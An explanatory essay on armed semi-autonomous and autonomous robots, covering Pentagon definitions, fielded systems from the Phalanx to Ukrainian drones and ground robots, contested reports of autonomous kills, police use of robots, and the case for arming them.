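# Arming semi-autonomous robots and trusting them with lethal force

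## What is a semi-autonomous weapon, and who decides when it fires?

A semi-autonomous weapon carries out part of an attack by itself but engages only targets that a human operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and fire on targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have used both for decades. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on the subject at the Pentagon, begin their short history in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026) with a light-chasing "electric dog" of 1916, whose inventor promised that boats and torpedoes would guide themselves in the same way. In the Vietnam War, American aircraft dropped bombs that steered themselves onto bridges that people had selected. In the 1980s, the US Army fielded the Patriot missile system and the Navy fielded the Phalanx,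 a shipborne gun. Both can detect and fire on incoming threats faster than any human.

Those two defences shoot mainly at missiles and aircraft. Sentry guns, small attack drones and armed ground robots may be used against people, and police as well as soldiers may operate them. How autonomous such a machine is depends on which steps of an attack its users leave to it.

### The steps of an attack

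Suppose a gun stands on a post at the perimeter of a military base, with a thermal camera, a computer and a cable to the guard room. One night the camera picks up a warm, moving shape 300 metres away (detection). Software compares the shape with its target profile, the set of sensed features that the weapon treats as signs of a target, and classifies it as a person carrying a rifle (identification). The gun turns to follow him (tracking). A person or the software then chooses this man, out of everyone in view, as the one to shoot at (selection), and someone with the authority permits the shot (authorisation). The gun fires, and somebody then has to work out whether the shot hit, whom it hit and whether to shoot again (assessment).

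Using a machine to detect and track targets causes little controversy. The argument is about selection and authorisation, which people often conflate because a human sentry may do both in the same second. But they can also happen hours apart. In the afternoon, an officer might authorise fire on anyone who crosses the wire after dark, without knowing who will come. A human sentry on duty that night would select the individual, but if the gun is operating alone, its software does. The only human authorisation is then the one the officer gave for a whole class of people before any of them appeared.

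### One gun, three settings

The best-known definitions come from *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from November 2012. The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, wrote them for its own use, but *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* describes the 2012 wording as widely used in the international debate. The definitions classify weapons by what the operator does, not by how sophisticated the software is.

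When the perimeter gun is set to require approval before each shot, it is semi-autonomous, which the directive defines as a weapon that "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense still allows the software to acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and steer a munition onto its target. Even with this setting, the software may decide when to fire, but the operator must choose the target.

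That choice can cover more than one person. A "specific target group" is a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class, such as a particular model of tank. Under that rule, the guard could mark the four men now cutting the fence, and the gun would still be semi-autonomous if it fired on each of them without a further request. If he instead set it to fire on anyone with a rifle, the gun would be autonomous, because he would have named a class and left the software to determine who belonged to it.

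In the second setting, the gun displays the man on the guard's screen, counts down ten seconds and fires unless the guard presses a key. The software has selected the target, so the gun is an autonomous weapon however closely the guard is watching. It belongs to a subclass that the department calls operator-supervised, which requires more than a stop key. The weapon must be designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement, even when it malfunctions, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Ten seconds might be enough for that. A countdown of half a second would give the guard no real chance to press the key, and the gun would hardly fit the definition.

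In the third setting nobody is watching, and the gun fires alone. The last human act was to switch it on.

| Step | Approval before each shot | Fire unless stopped | Fire alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Machine; guard checks the image | Machine; guard can check if time allows | Machine |
| Track | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Select | Guard | Machine | Machine |
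| Authorise | Guard, for each target | Officer, in advance and for a class; guard can veto | Officer, in advance and for a class |
| Fire | Machine, after approval | Machine, after the countdown | Machine |
| Assess | Guard | Guard or machine | Machine or nobody |
| Category | Semi-autonomous | Supervised autonomous | Autonomous |

The gun has the same camera, barrel and target profile in all three columns. An operator could switch it from the first to the third by changing a setting, and an inspector looking at it from outside could not tell which one was active. The AI news outlet Transformer similarly reports in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* (2026) that people often stay involved in attacks by current drones because the hardware is limited, but sometimes "just as a software choice".

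Operators of some weapons switch modes during a fight. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz told Schneider that a Phalanx operator who faces too many incoming missiles can switch on an algorithm that targets and hits them. The Pentagon's rules account for such switching by treating a weapon with any autonomous mode as autonomous when officials decide whether it needs senior approval, even if its unit plans to leave that mode off.

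### Why a fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous

Unlike the perimeter gun in its first setting, some semi-autonomous weapons are out of human control before impact. One example is the fire-and-forget missile. In Horowitz's account to Schneider, a pilot believes that an enemy radar is at a certain place and is a legitimate target, and presses the launch button. The missile flies some distance, turns on its seeker (the sensor that searches for the target), detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises or controls it after launch. Horowitz pointed out that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital.

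The missile is semi-autonomous because the pilot selected the radar beforehand. Procedure connects that choice to the explosion. The Department of Defense classes such missiles as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that "maximize the probability" that the seeker, when it activates, has only the selected target in its field of search. The seeker may therefore sometimes find something else. The perimeter gun could make the same kind of mistake if the guard marked a man who then walked behind a truck, and the software locked on to a different man who emerged from the other side. It would still be a semi-autonomous weapon, because the definition depends on what the weapon "is intended" to engage, regardless of what it hits.

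The same missile can therefore be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how it is used. If a crew fires it at a radar whose position they know, a person has selected the target. If they fire it into a district where they only expect some enemy radar to switch on, the seeker selects the target, because the crew has chosen a type of target, which doesn't count as a target group under the department's definition. Many attack drones raise a smaller version of this issue because they use terminal guidance, software that steers the drone over the last stretch to a target, often after its radio link is lost. Once a human has selected a target for the Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone used in Ukraine, the drone can carry out the rest of the attack by itself, according to Transformer.

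### The dispute over the words

There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. Negotiators in Geneva began working on one about a decade ago. Horowitz and Kahn report for the Council on Foreign Relations that the negotiators agreed only in 2026 on a way to characterise such weapons, which still falls short of a definition. In a 2019 report quoted by Transformer, the International Committee of the Red Cross found "no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems".

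This confusion makes it hard to compare claims about how widely autonomous weapons are used. Horowitz told Schneider that about 40 militaries have deployed them since the early 1980s. Transformer wrote in 2026 that none of the weapons being used in Ukraine or developed for Taiwan was fully autonomous yet. Both statements can be true because they use different definitions. Horowitz was counting weapons like the Phalanx, which select and engage targets once an operator has switched them on, while Transformer counts a weapon as fully autonomous only if no human takes part at any point in the attack. By that standard, even the perimeter gun that fires on its own might not count, because a person installed it and turned it on.

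What a rule would prohibit depends on which meaning of "autonomous weapon" it adopts. A treaty that banned autonomous weapons in the Pentagon's sense, with no exceptions, would take away ship defences that navies have relied on for forty years. A treaty that banned only machines that decide entirely on their own whom to kill might not affect any weapon in service. Horowitz complained to Schneider that people find it hard to say what they want to forbid without including weapons that most of them accept. He has a stake in the matter because he oversaw the office that rewrote the directive, but the difficulty is real.

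In early 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, directed it to designate the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused the military unrestricted access to its models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the split arose partly from the difference between "fully autonomous weapons", the term used by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's term, "autonomous weapon systems". On an ordinary reading, "fully autonomous" describes the perimeter gun that fires alone, but may or may not describe the gun that a guard can stop. The Pentagon's term covers both. Hours after Hegseth's order, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, which barred the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". If those words mean what they do in the directive, the ban does not cover a gun that waits for a guard's approval, even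 if an AI model finds, classifies and ranks the people for him.

The directive's 2023 text drops the word "human" before "operator", but this is less alarming than it looks because the text defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023), a critic of the policy, noted. The larger complaint is that officials, companies and campaigners use the same terms for different machines. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) proposes keeping the existing definitions and updating them. The proposal came after the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days in June to revise the directive.

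Horowitz and Kahn go further and doubt that a yes-or-no definition is adequate. They treat autonomy as a spectrum, measured by how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets. This view has some merit. A perimeter gun that fires alone, but only for one hour and only at a strip of ground behind three fences, has less discretion than a drone that searches a town for a day while an operator watches. Yet the definitions class the drone as supervised and the gun as unsupervised. But a soldier still needs to know whether a given setting is permitted, and any rule that settles this has to draw a line somewhere on the spectrum.

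Some militaries also use AI to recommend targets to commanders. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that this decision-support software is not a weapon system, because humans decide whether to pass the targets on. That classification is correct, but software can still find a target, a human can approve it and a semi-autonomous weapon can strike it. A human would be recorded as selecting the target, even though the software had already made most of the judgement. In Schneider's summary, Horowitz worries less about killer drones than about generals who trust their dashboards too much.

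Military writers describe the same differences more loosely. A human is "in the loop" if the machine waits for approval, "on the loop" if the human can only stop it, and "out of the loop" if the human can do neither. Bloomberg News reviewed US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026. Its report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a planned move from systems "in which a human initiates actions" to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". For the perimeter gun, that would be a move from the first setting to the second. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

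### Three rules for any attack

The people who use the gun in war remain under the law of war, whatever setting it is on. Police work under different and stricter rules. Under the principle of distinction, soldiers and others using the gun in war may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack that they expect to cause excessive civilian harm relative to the expected military advantage. Under the rule of precautions in attack, they must do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or the harm would be excessive.

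A target profile captures these rules imperfectly. "Person with a rifle" describes an enemy soldier, but also a farmer guarding his goats and a soldier walking up to surrender. If the guard must approve each shot, he can look at the screen and consider which of them he is seeing. If the gun fires without approval, an officer has to make that judgement before switching it on, for everyone who might come to the fence that night, and nobody is at the screen to call off a shot that shouldn't be fired.

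### Relying on a machine and trusting a person

A base commander who replaces a sentry with the gun expects it, like the sentry, to keep watch, detect whatever approaches and hit what it aims at. The commander is relying on the machine, and tests can show how far that reliance is justified, for instance by counting how often the gun classes a harmless person as a target (a false positive).

The commander expects more from the sentry than from the gun. He expects restraint, even in cases his orders never mentioned, such as a boy with a stick or a lawful target whom there is no longer any reason to shoot. He also expects the sentry to answer for his actions by explaining them and accepting punishment if he did wrong. To expect this of someone is to trust him. People repair or scrap a machine that fails them, but they blame a person who does. Engineers can program the gun to hold fire in circumstances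 they have thought of, but this kind of restraint belongs to the engineers, who must also answer for it.

People use "trust" for both attitudes, and so do researchers who study how people work with machines. By "calibrated trust", these researchers mean relying on a machine as much as its reliability in the current conditions warrants. If the commander has seen the gun tested only on clear nights but lets it fire in thick fog unless someone stops it, he is relying on it more than his evidence justifies.

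## Which armed robots are in use, and what do they decide for themselves?

Few of the armed robots now in use choose their own targets. Those that do are mostly older weapons that shoot at missiles, aircraft or radars, while the newer robots that shoot at people usually have an operator controlling them by radio. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross told states that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against military objects, for short periods, in places without civilians and under close supervision, according to *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a legal teaching case by Rešlová. If the 2026 claims are true, Russia and Ukraine have begun to loosen those limits.

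| System | What it senses | What the software does | What a person does | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx ship gun | Fast objects, by radar | Every step, in automatic mode | Switches the mode on and can stop it | Strong |
| SGR-A1 sentry gun (South Korea) | Heat, shape and movement | Detects and tracks; accounts of firing conflict | Approves fire, by the maker's account | Weak |
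| Border guns (Israel) | Camera images and other border sensors | Helps to find targets and aim | Selects and fires from a control room | Moderate |
| Harpy (Israel) | Radar emissions | Every step after launch | Chooses the area and type of target | Strong on the design |
| Drones with terminal guidance (Ukraine) | Camera images | Follows a marked target and steers | Selects and marks the target | Strong on the method |
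| Ground robots with guns (Ukraine) | Camera images | Little or none of the targeting | Drives, selects and fires by remote control | Video and army claims |
| Bullfrog gun (United States) | Camera images | Detects, identifies, tracks and aims | Approves fire | Mostly the maker's claims |

### Ship defences and sentry guns

The Phalanx finds its targets mainly by radar. Its computer uses an object's speed and whether it is heading for the ship to determine whether to treat it as a threat. In automatic mode the gun then aims and fires, tracks both the target and its own bullets on radar to correct its aim, and stops when it registers a kill. Sailors can keep it from firing, but a missile within the gun's range of about a mile will reach the ship within seconds.

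This target profile is based almost entirely on motion. Few harmless things fly fast and straight at a warship, so the profile works well at sea, though not perfectly. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx on the American frigate Jarrett fired at chaff, metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to decoy missiles, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri. Armies also use a land version of the gun to protect bases from rockets and mortar shells.

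The closest real counterpart to the perimeter gun is the SGR-A1, which the South Korean company Samsung Techwin developed in the 2000s for the border with North Korea. It combines daylight and infrared cameras with a machine gun, and its software detects and tracks people who approach and can challenge them for a password. Almost nobody may enter the demilitarised zone, so the designers could treat any person there as a probable intruder. They could not assume this in a town.

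Accounts conflict over who decides when the SGR-A1 sentry gun fires. Early publicity and press coverage described a mode in which the gun could open fire by itself, but the manufacturer later insisted that a soldier had to give the command. South Korea has released too little information to show which account is right. Both could be accurate if the gun has an automatic mode that its users keep switched off.

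From about 2008 the Israeli army installed machine guns in armoured turrets along the fence around Gaza and linked them to cameras and other sensors. Soldiers in a control room watch the footage, choose a target and fire. In 2022 the army put a remote-controlled turret at a checkpoint in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. Its software helps the operator keep aim on a moving person. The army said the turret would fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped rounds rather than live ammunition.

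### Weapons that search for radars

The Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the 1980s, looks like a cross between a missile and a small aircraft. A crew launches it from the ground towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It can circle there for up to nine hours, according to a Verge article that Rešlová reproduces. It scans for radar emissions and dives onto whatever is sending them. The long wait matters because air defence crews often switch off their radars to hide from such weapons.

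The Harpy is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition because its crew choose only an area and a type of target, and its software selects the individual targets. The military calls weapons that circle and wait like this loitering munitions. Not all of them are autonomous; with many, an operator watches through the weapon's camera and chooses what it hits.

Many people tolerate the Harpy because its target profile is narrow. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher who follows drone warfare, told The Verge that a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack. The profile contains no information about what is next to the radar, which is the problem Horowitz raised with his example of a radar on the roof of a school. But the Harpy almost never mistakes a person for a target, whereas a weapon that identifies targets by camera can.

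More recently, a NATO-backed Swedish drone picked its own target and bombed it, but relied on a map that a person had drawn, according to Amir (2026) in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. Such a map can restrict where the software looks, but the software still has to select which object to hit within those limits.

### Drones that finish the attack

The pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine normally uses its video feed to find a target and steer the drone into it. Jamming often cuts the radio link just before impact, and so does the ground once the drone drops low. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target while he still has a picture. The software then follows the marked object in the camera image and flies the drone into it.

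The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, studied these systems, drawing on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. The study found that the modules raise hit rates considerably, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. One company mass-produces a module for $50 to $100, and the most widely used system can follow targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour.

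The drone is semi-autonomous as long as the pilot marks the target. Some drones also carry automatic target recognition, software that finds and labels tanks, vehicles or soldiers in the picture, on average from about a kilometre away in combat. A drone that can both recognise targets and lock onto them already has most of the parts of an autonomous weapon. Its makers would only have to let it lock onto whatever the software finds, without waiting for the pilot.

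CSIS found no system fielded in Ukraine that ran the whole sequence from identification to strike by itself. Some of its figures date from 2024, when Ukraine produced about two million drones and its armed forces bought 10,000 AI-enhanced ones. The finding may therefore predate the trials that both sides have carried out since then.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's armed ground robots decide far less for themselves than a Harpy does, though they look more like the popular idea of a killer robot. They are small wheeled or tracked vehicles that carry a machine gun, a grenade launcher or an explosive charge. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* explains that the operator drives the robot by remote control, sometimes from miles away, using a low-mounted camera while a reconnaissance drone watches from above. The operator also has to keep control of the robot despite enemy jamming.

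In December 2024, Ukrainian units attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, in Kharkiv Oblast, with ground robots instead of infantry. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reported that this was the first such operation, according to *Imagini în premieră* on Romania's Antena 3. CSIS says operators steered the robots by hand.

In July 2025, the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade claimed that it had captured a position and taken prisoners using only robots and drones. According to the brigade, as reported in *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (Hubina, 2025), flying drones and exploding robots first struck the Russian fortifications. When another robot approached the wrecked dugout, the survivors surrendered to stop it from detonating, and drones escorted them to Ukrainian lines. The video supports the claim that soldiers surrendered.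 Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* describes robots carrying 66 pounds of explosives each, a cardboard sign above a trench reading "We want to surrender", and two Russian soldiers climbing out.

The brigade's claim to be first is less well supported. CNN's *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) calls it hard to corroborate. In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that unmanned systems had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war. Dagens' *Robots take the lead in Ukraine's latest battlefield move* notes that officials did not say where the operation happened or how long it lasted. According to a Finnish report, Verkkouutiset's *Robotit eivät vuoda verta*, the unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, told Politico that it had taken place in the summer of 2025. Zelensky was apparently re-announcing the surrender of July 2025.

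Taking a trench with robots is easier than keeping it. Deccan Herald reports that soldiers must move in afterwards to hold the ground, or at least to replace the batteries. The best-known counterexample comes from the Third Army Corps, the brigade's parent formation, which said late in 2025 that a single robot with a machine gun had held off a Russian advance for 45 days. The corps said the robot needed light maintenance and a recharge every two days, so somebody had to tend it about twenty times. Even if the claim is true, that robot is a poor guide to the rest, because most ground robots last about 24 hours before their batteries die or the enemy destroys them. Robert Tollast, a land warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, expects ground drones to struggle to hold territory and compared them to tanks without infantry.

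Armed robots have been used in attacks that killed soldiers. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026) reports that operators attacked a five-man Russian squad hiding in buildings north of Dobropillia, in Donetsk Oblast, with three aerial drones and two ground robots carrying heavy machine guns, killing all five men. Antena 3 describes a similar assault by Ukraine's 33rd Separate Assault Regiment, which says it intercepted radio calls in which the Russians reported machine-gun fire without realising that robots were shooting at them. Both reports describe people controlling the robots remotely and choosing the targets.

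Russian channels published footage in November 2026 of what they said was a much larger attack near Lyman. They counted 28 robots, 20 with grenade launchers and eight with explosive charges, and said that Russian drones had destroyed them. Defence24 treats the number and the outcome as unconfirmed. David Axe, in *Роботи замість піхоти*, calls the attack the largest confirmed one by ground robots in the war, although he concedes that the footage doesn't show whether any robot got close enough to fire. Defence24's caution is the better reading, because almost all the details come from the Russian side.

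Fighting is also a small part of what these machines do. Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, the vast majority of them simple supply runs, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. Verkkouutiset describes the more than 9,000 missions in March as supply and evacuation trips, and Dagens includes them in a total of 22,000 for the quarter. Deccan Herald attributed the March missions to armed robots, probably because it mistook the figure for all robots for the figure for armed ones.

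Zinkevych wants many more ground robots but doubts that they should choose their own targets. "The final decision must always be made by a human," he told CNN, and he asked how anyone could be sure that an AI would tell friend from foe.

### The Bullfrog

In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected the Bullfrog, a robotic mount that aims an ordinary machine gun, to shoot down drones. The Marines plan to add it to a two-vehicle air defence system that now relies heavily on electronic warfare, according to Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026). The Army and Navy already use the Bullfrog. According to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people*, its software can detect, identify and track a target and aim the gun, then present the target to an operator, who approves the shot. The Bullfrog is therefore semi-autonomous,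 like the perimeter gun in its first setting.

Others class the gun differently. Its maker, Allen Control Systems, advertises it as an "autonomous weapon system". Elliot Winter, a law lecturer at Newcastle University, cites it in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* as fielded hardware that meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. It doesn't meet that definition if an operator has to approve every target. But the company told the news site The Register that the gun has "robust software protections" against engaging targets fully autonomously, including human ones. An engineer could presumably remove those protections. It is unclear from the statement whether the gun has an autonomous mode that the software blocks. If it does, the gun would fall under the Pentagon's definition even if nobody used that mode.

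The company sells the Bullfrog as a defence against drones, but its footage shows the gun switching from aerial to ground targets, and the company has confirmed that the gun can identify and target people. The gun has a range of about 800 metres against both. A camera can pick out a drone against the sky fairly easily, and little else up there looks like one, but on the ground the same camera would have to tell a soldier from everyone else.

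### Has an autonomous weapon already killed someone?

Air defences with automatic modes killed people by mistake long before the present claims about drones that search for people, vehicles or buildings on the ground. Notably, Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

The first widely noticed report that armed robots may have attacked without human control came from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya in March 2021. It described fighting near Tripoli a year earlier, in which government forces routed troops loyal to the general Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating convoys and soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. According to the panel, these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an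 operator.

By the end of May, Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) was reporting that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers. It added that this, if confirmed, would probably be the first known case of a machine-learning weapon killing someone. The panel's wording supports a weaker claim. The word "or" leaves open which weapon attacked whom, and "programmed to" describes what the drones could do. The panel never stated that one of them struck without a link to its operator. It did mention "significant casualties", but as the paragraph is written, the phrase refers to Haftar's air-defence systems, which the drones were helping to defeat. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) likewise found no firm statement in the report that such systems had killed anyone.

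Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, agreed that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but told The Verge that "we don't necessarily know if it was". He noted that missiles and howitzers were firing in the same battle, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. The manufacturer, STM, advertised algorithms that could respond to vehicles and people, but its advertising doesn't show how the drones operated in this attack. Kallenborn also observed that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether it is flying autonomously or under manual control, so a witness on the ground could not have told which it was.

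Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist in June 2026 that a military unit had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar two years earlier. He said the drones flew three to five kilometres and then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them, and that nobody had a link to the drones or could see their video. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said (Tyson, 2026, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*).

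The magazine's headline, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), which appears on an Oxford Internet Institute page, presents the deaths as fact, but the evidence for them is thin. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, but no recording shows the attack itself. According to a Ukrainian summary, Інше ТВ's *Українські дрони з ШІ "Термінатор" пройшли випробування* (2026), Kokhanovskyi was not there and did not name the unit, and the defence ministry did not answer questions. He had supplied the technology and was speaking at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy had organised. The date is also uncertain. He placed the trial during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and the one around Bakhmut took place in 2023.

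The trial is still plausible, since engineers could build such a drone from parts that Ukraine already had. But the bodies on the ground are weak evidence that the drones killed anyone, because shells, mines and piloted drones killed soldiers on that front every day. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed* (2026) puts the number of dead at two and says the case would, "if true", be the most concrete confirmation yet of a machine killing by its own decision.

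Kokhanovskyi said the army had not repeated the test on a larger scale because the defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the last stage of an attack. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose regiment did not take part in the test, denied that his unit uses drones that select and strike targets without an operator. Both statements appear in Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*.

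The best physical evidence of software choosing a target comes from the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station, hit a nearby building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times reported in August that Ukrainian officers and specialists had examined the wreckage and concluded that software had chosen the target. According to The Insider's account of that report, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, Russian operators had directed the drone to that station, and the software then picked a target, probably propane tanks.

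The investigators found small Nvidia computers of a type used for robotics and machine vision, and Nvidia confirmed the type from photographs. They found no antennas for remote control. They also read unencrypted data on a module, which contained pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the system had learned to recognise and attack. The missing antennas prove little by themselves, since a drone can also fly a preprogrammed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes. The code is much stronger evidence, but summaries of the investigation differ on whether it came from the drone that killed the three people. The Insider refers to computers in other Russian drones, whereas International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* also includes debris from the July attack.

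Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, though Rzeczpospolita reports that she made this conditional on the findings being confirmed. Some headlines made stronger claims. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which describes the drone as guided entirely by AI, omit the operators' role in the attack, but people sent the drone to the petrol station. If they regarded the whole station as the target, the software only chose where to hit it, and the drone resembles a semi-autonomous missile. If they sent it to look for any propane tank in the area, it was an autonomous weapon. Reports of its training suggest the second interpretation but don't prove it. In either case, the deaths occurred because the drone failed to fly around a building, and there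 is no sign that the software mistook the victims for a target.

Both sides have tested more such weapons. In 2025 Ukrainian intelligence disclosed a Russian drone, the V2U, which it said could select targets by itself using the same type of Nvidia computer. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested fully autonomous systems against fuel stores and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea. According to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*, he said those tests killed no civilians. Fedorov was in a position to know that Ukraine had used autonomous weapons in attacks, but his claim about civilian deaths has no independent support.

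### Armed robots in policing

Police have killed someone with a robot that had no autonomy. On 7 July 2016 a gunman, Micah Johnson, shot dead five police officers in Dallas and then barricaded himself inside a college building. After some hours of failed negotiations, officers fixed about a pound of plastic explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it by remote control to a wall near Johnson and set off the charge, which killed him. A person carried out every step from identifying Johnson to authorising the attack. The killing was widely reported as the first by American police using a robot.

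The police chief, David Brown, defended the decision by saying that any other option would have put his officers in grave danger. Johnson had already killed five people, and an officer who tried to reach him would have had to cross his line of fire. Critics replied that the robot weakened this argument, because if a machine can approach the gunman, officers can stay behind cover and may have time to wait him out or use something less deadly. They also feared that a method that puts police at so little risk would spread to less desperate cases. The disagreement depends largely on whether Johnson could still have shot someone while the police waited. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers.

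A 2021 California law requires police to get approval from their elected local government for military equipment, and San Francisco's draft policy covered robots. On 29 November 2022, the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots for deadly force if lives were at imminent risk and no other option was adequate. The police department said it had no plan to put guns on its robots but might send one with an explosive charge against a violent, armed suspect. Supporters wanted police to have this option when responding to mass shootings. Opponents argued that the policy would make killing easier and mainly endanger people in heavily policed neighbourhoods. After a week of protest, the board barred lethal use for the time being and sent the matter back to a committee.

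Police work under a stricter standard than soldiers. A soldier may attack an enemy combatant who is asleep or walking away, unless he has surrendered or is too badly injured to fight. The UN's Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, adopted in 1990, allow police to kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. American constitutional law requires that force be reasonable in the circumstances, which gives officers more latitude, but they still may not shoot a fleeing suspect unless he poses a serious threat.

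A target profile can't capture either police standard. "Person with a rifle" might describe a lawful target on a battlefield, but a police officer should normally shout a warning to that person and then judge what the person does next. Whether force is the last resort depends on what else the police could try, such as talking, waiting or retreating, which a camera on a gun can't detect. Remote control leaves the judgement with an officer, although he may see and hear less through the robot than he would at the scene.

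In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, which makes a four-legged robot called Spot, and five other companies (Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree) signed an open letter promising not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them. They also promised not to help others do so, and to check customers' plans where possible. They said they worried that armed robots would destroy public trust in machines that people might otherwise welcome into homes and workplaces. They also said they did not object to the existing technologies that states use to defend themselves and uphold their laws.

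The pledge is voluntary, and it doesn't cover companies that didn't sign it. A year before the pledge, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics, which did not sign, appeared at an American army trade show with a rifle on its back. Buyers can also bolt a weapon onto a robot without asking its maker. Defenders of armed robots can argue that if a company refuses to sell them to a country under invasion, soldiers have to do the dangerous work instead.

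That last point matters more in 2026 than when the companies wrote their letter. Ukraine's military has launched a competition for new ground robots, including humanoid ones, to "maximise the automation of the front lines" and reduce risks to its personnel. According to Noone, the announcement included an AI-generated picture of humanoid robots firing at human-shaped targets. Any police force with a bomb-disposal robot and some explosive could do what Dallas did, but it is hard to say how many would now be prepared to, because police forces publish nothing comparable to Ukraine's monthly mission counts.

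## What are the reasons for arming them?

Armies want armed robots because they keep soldiers out of danger, can finish an attack when the enemy jams the radio, and react faster than people. Some roboticists add that machines feel no anger, and some officials say that rivals will build them anyway. Several of these reasons support only removing the crew from a weapon and having an operator steer it remotely. They don't by themselves justify letting software finish an attack or choose the target.

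### Keeping soldiers out of danger

The best-known moral argument comes from Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the Naval Postgraduate School, who published it in 2010. Under his principle of unnecessary risk, anyone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must not, other things being equal, expose that person to a potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer methods can't. A commander breaks the principle by sending an engineer to defuse a bomb by hand when a robot would do it equally well, or by sending infantry into a trench that robots could take.

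Strawser was writing about remotely piloted aircraft, which he regarded as one more step in a long history of "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe" (quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, 2014). Bows and guns were earlier steps, and few people think archers and gunners should have fought at close range with swords instead.

The argument is strong in Ukraine, where Russian forces greatly outnumber the defenders. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian officials and manufacturers repeatedly described removing soldiers from direct combat as their central aim, and it calls this an existential necessity. Autonomous features also reduce the need for skilled pilots, who are scarce. Flying a small attack drone by hand takes long practice, but soldiers can learn to use one with these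 features in half an hour to a day.

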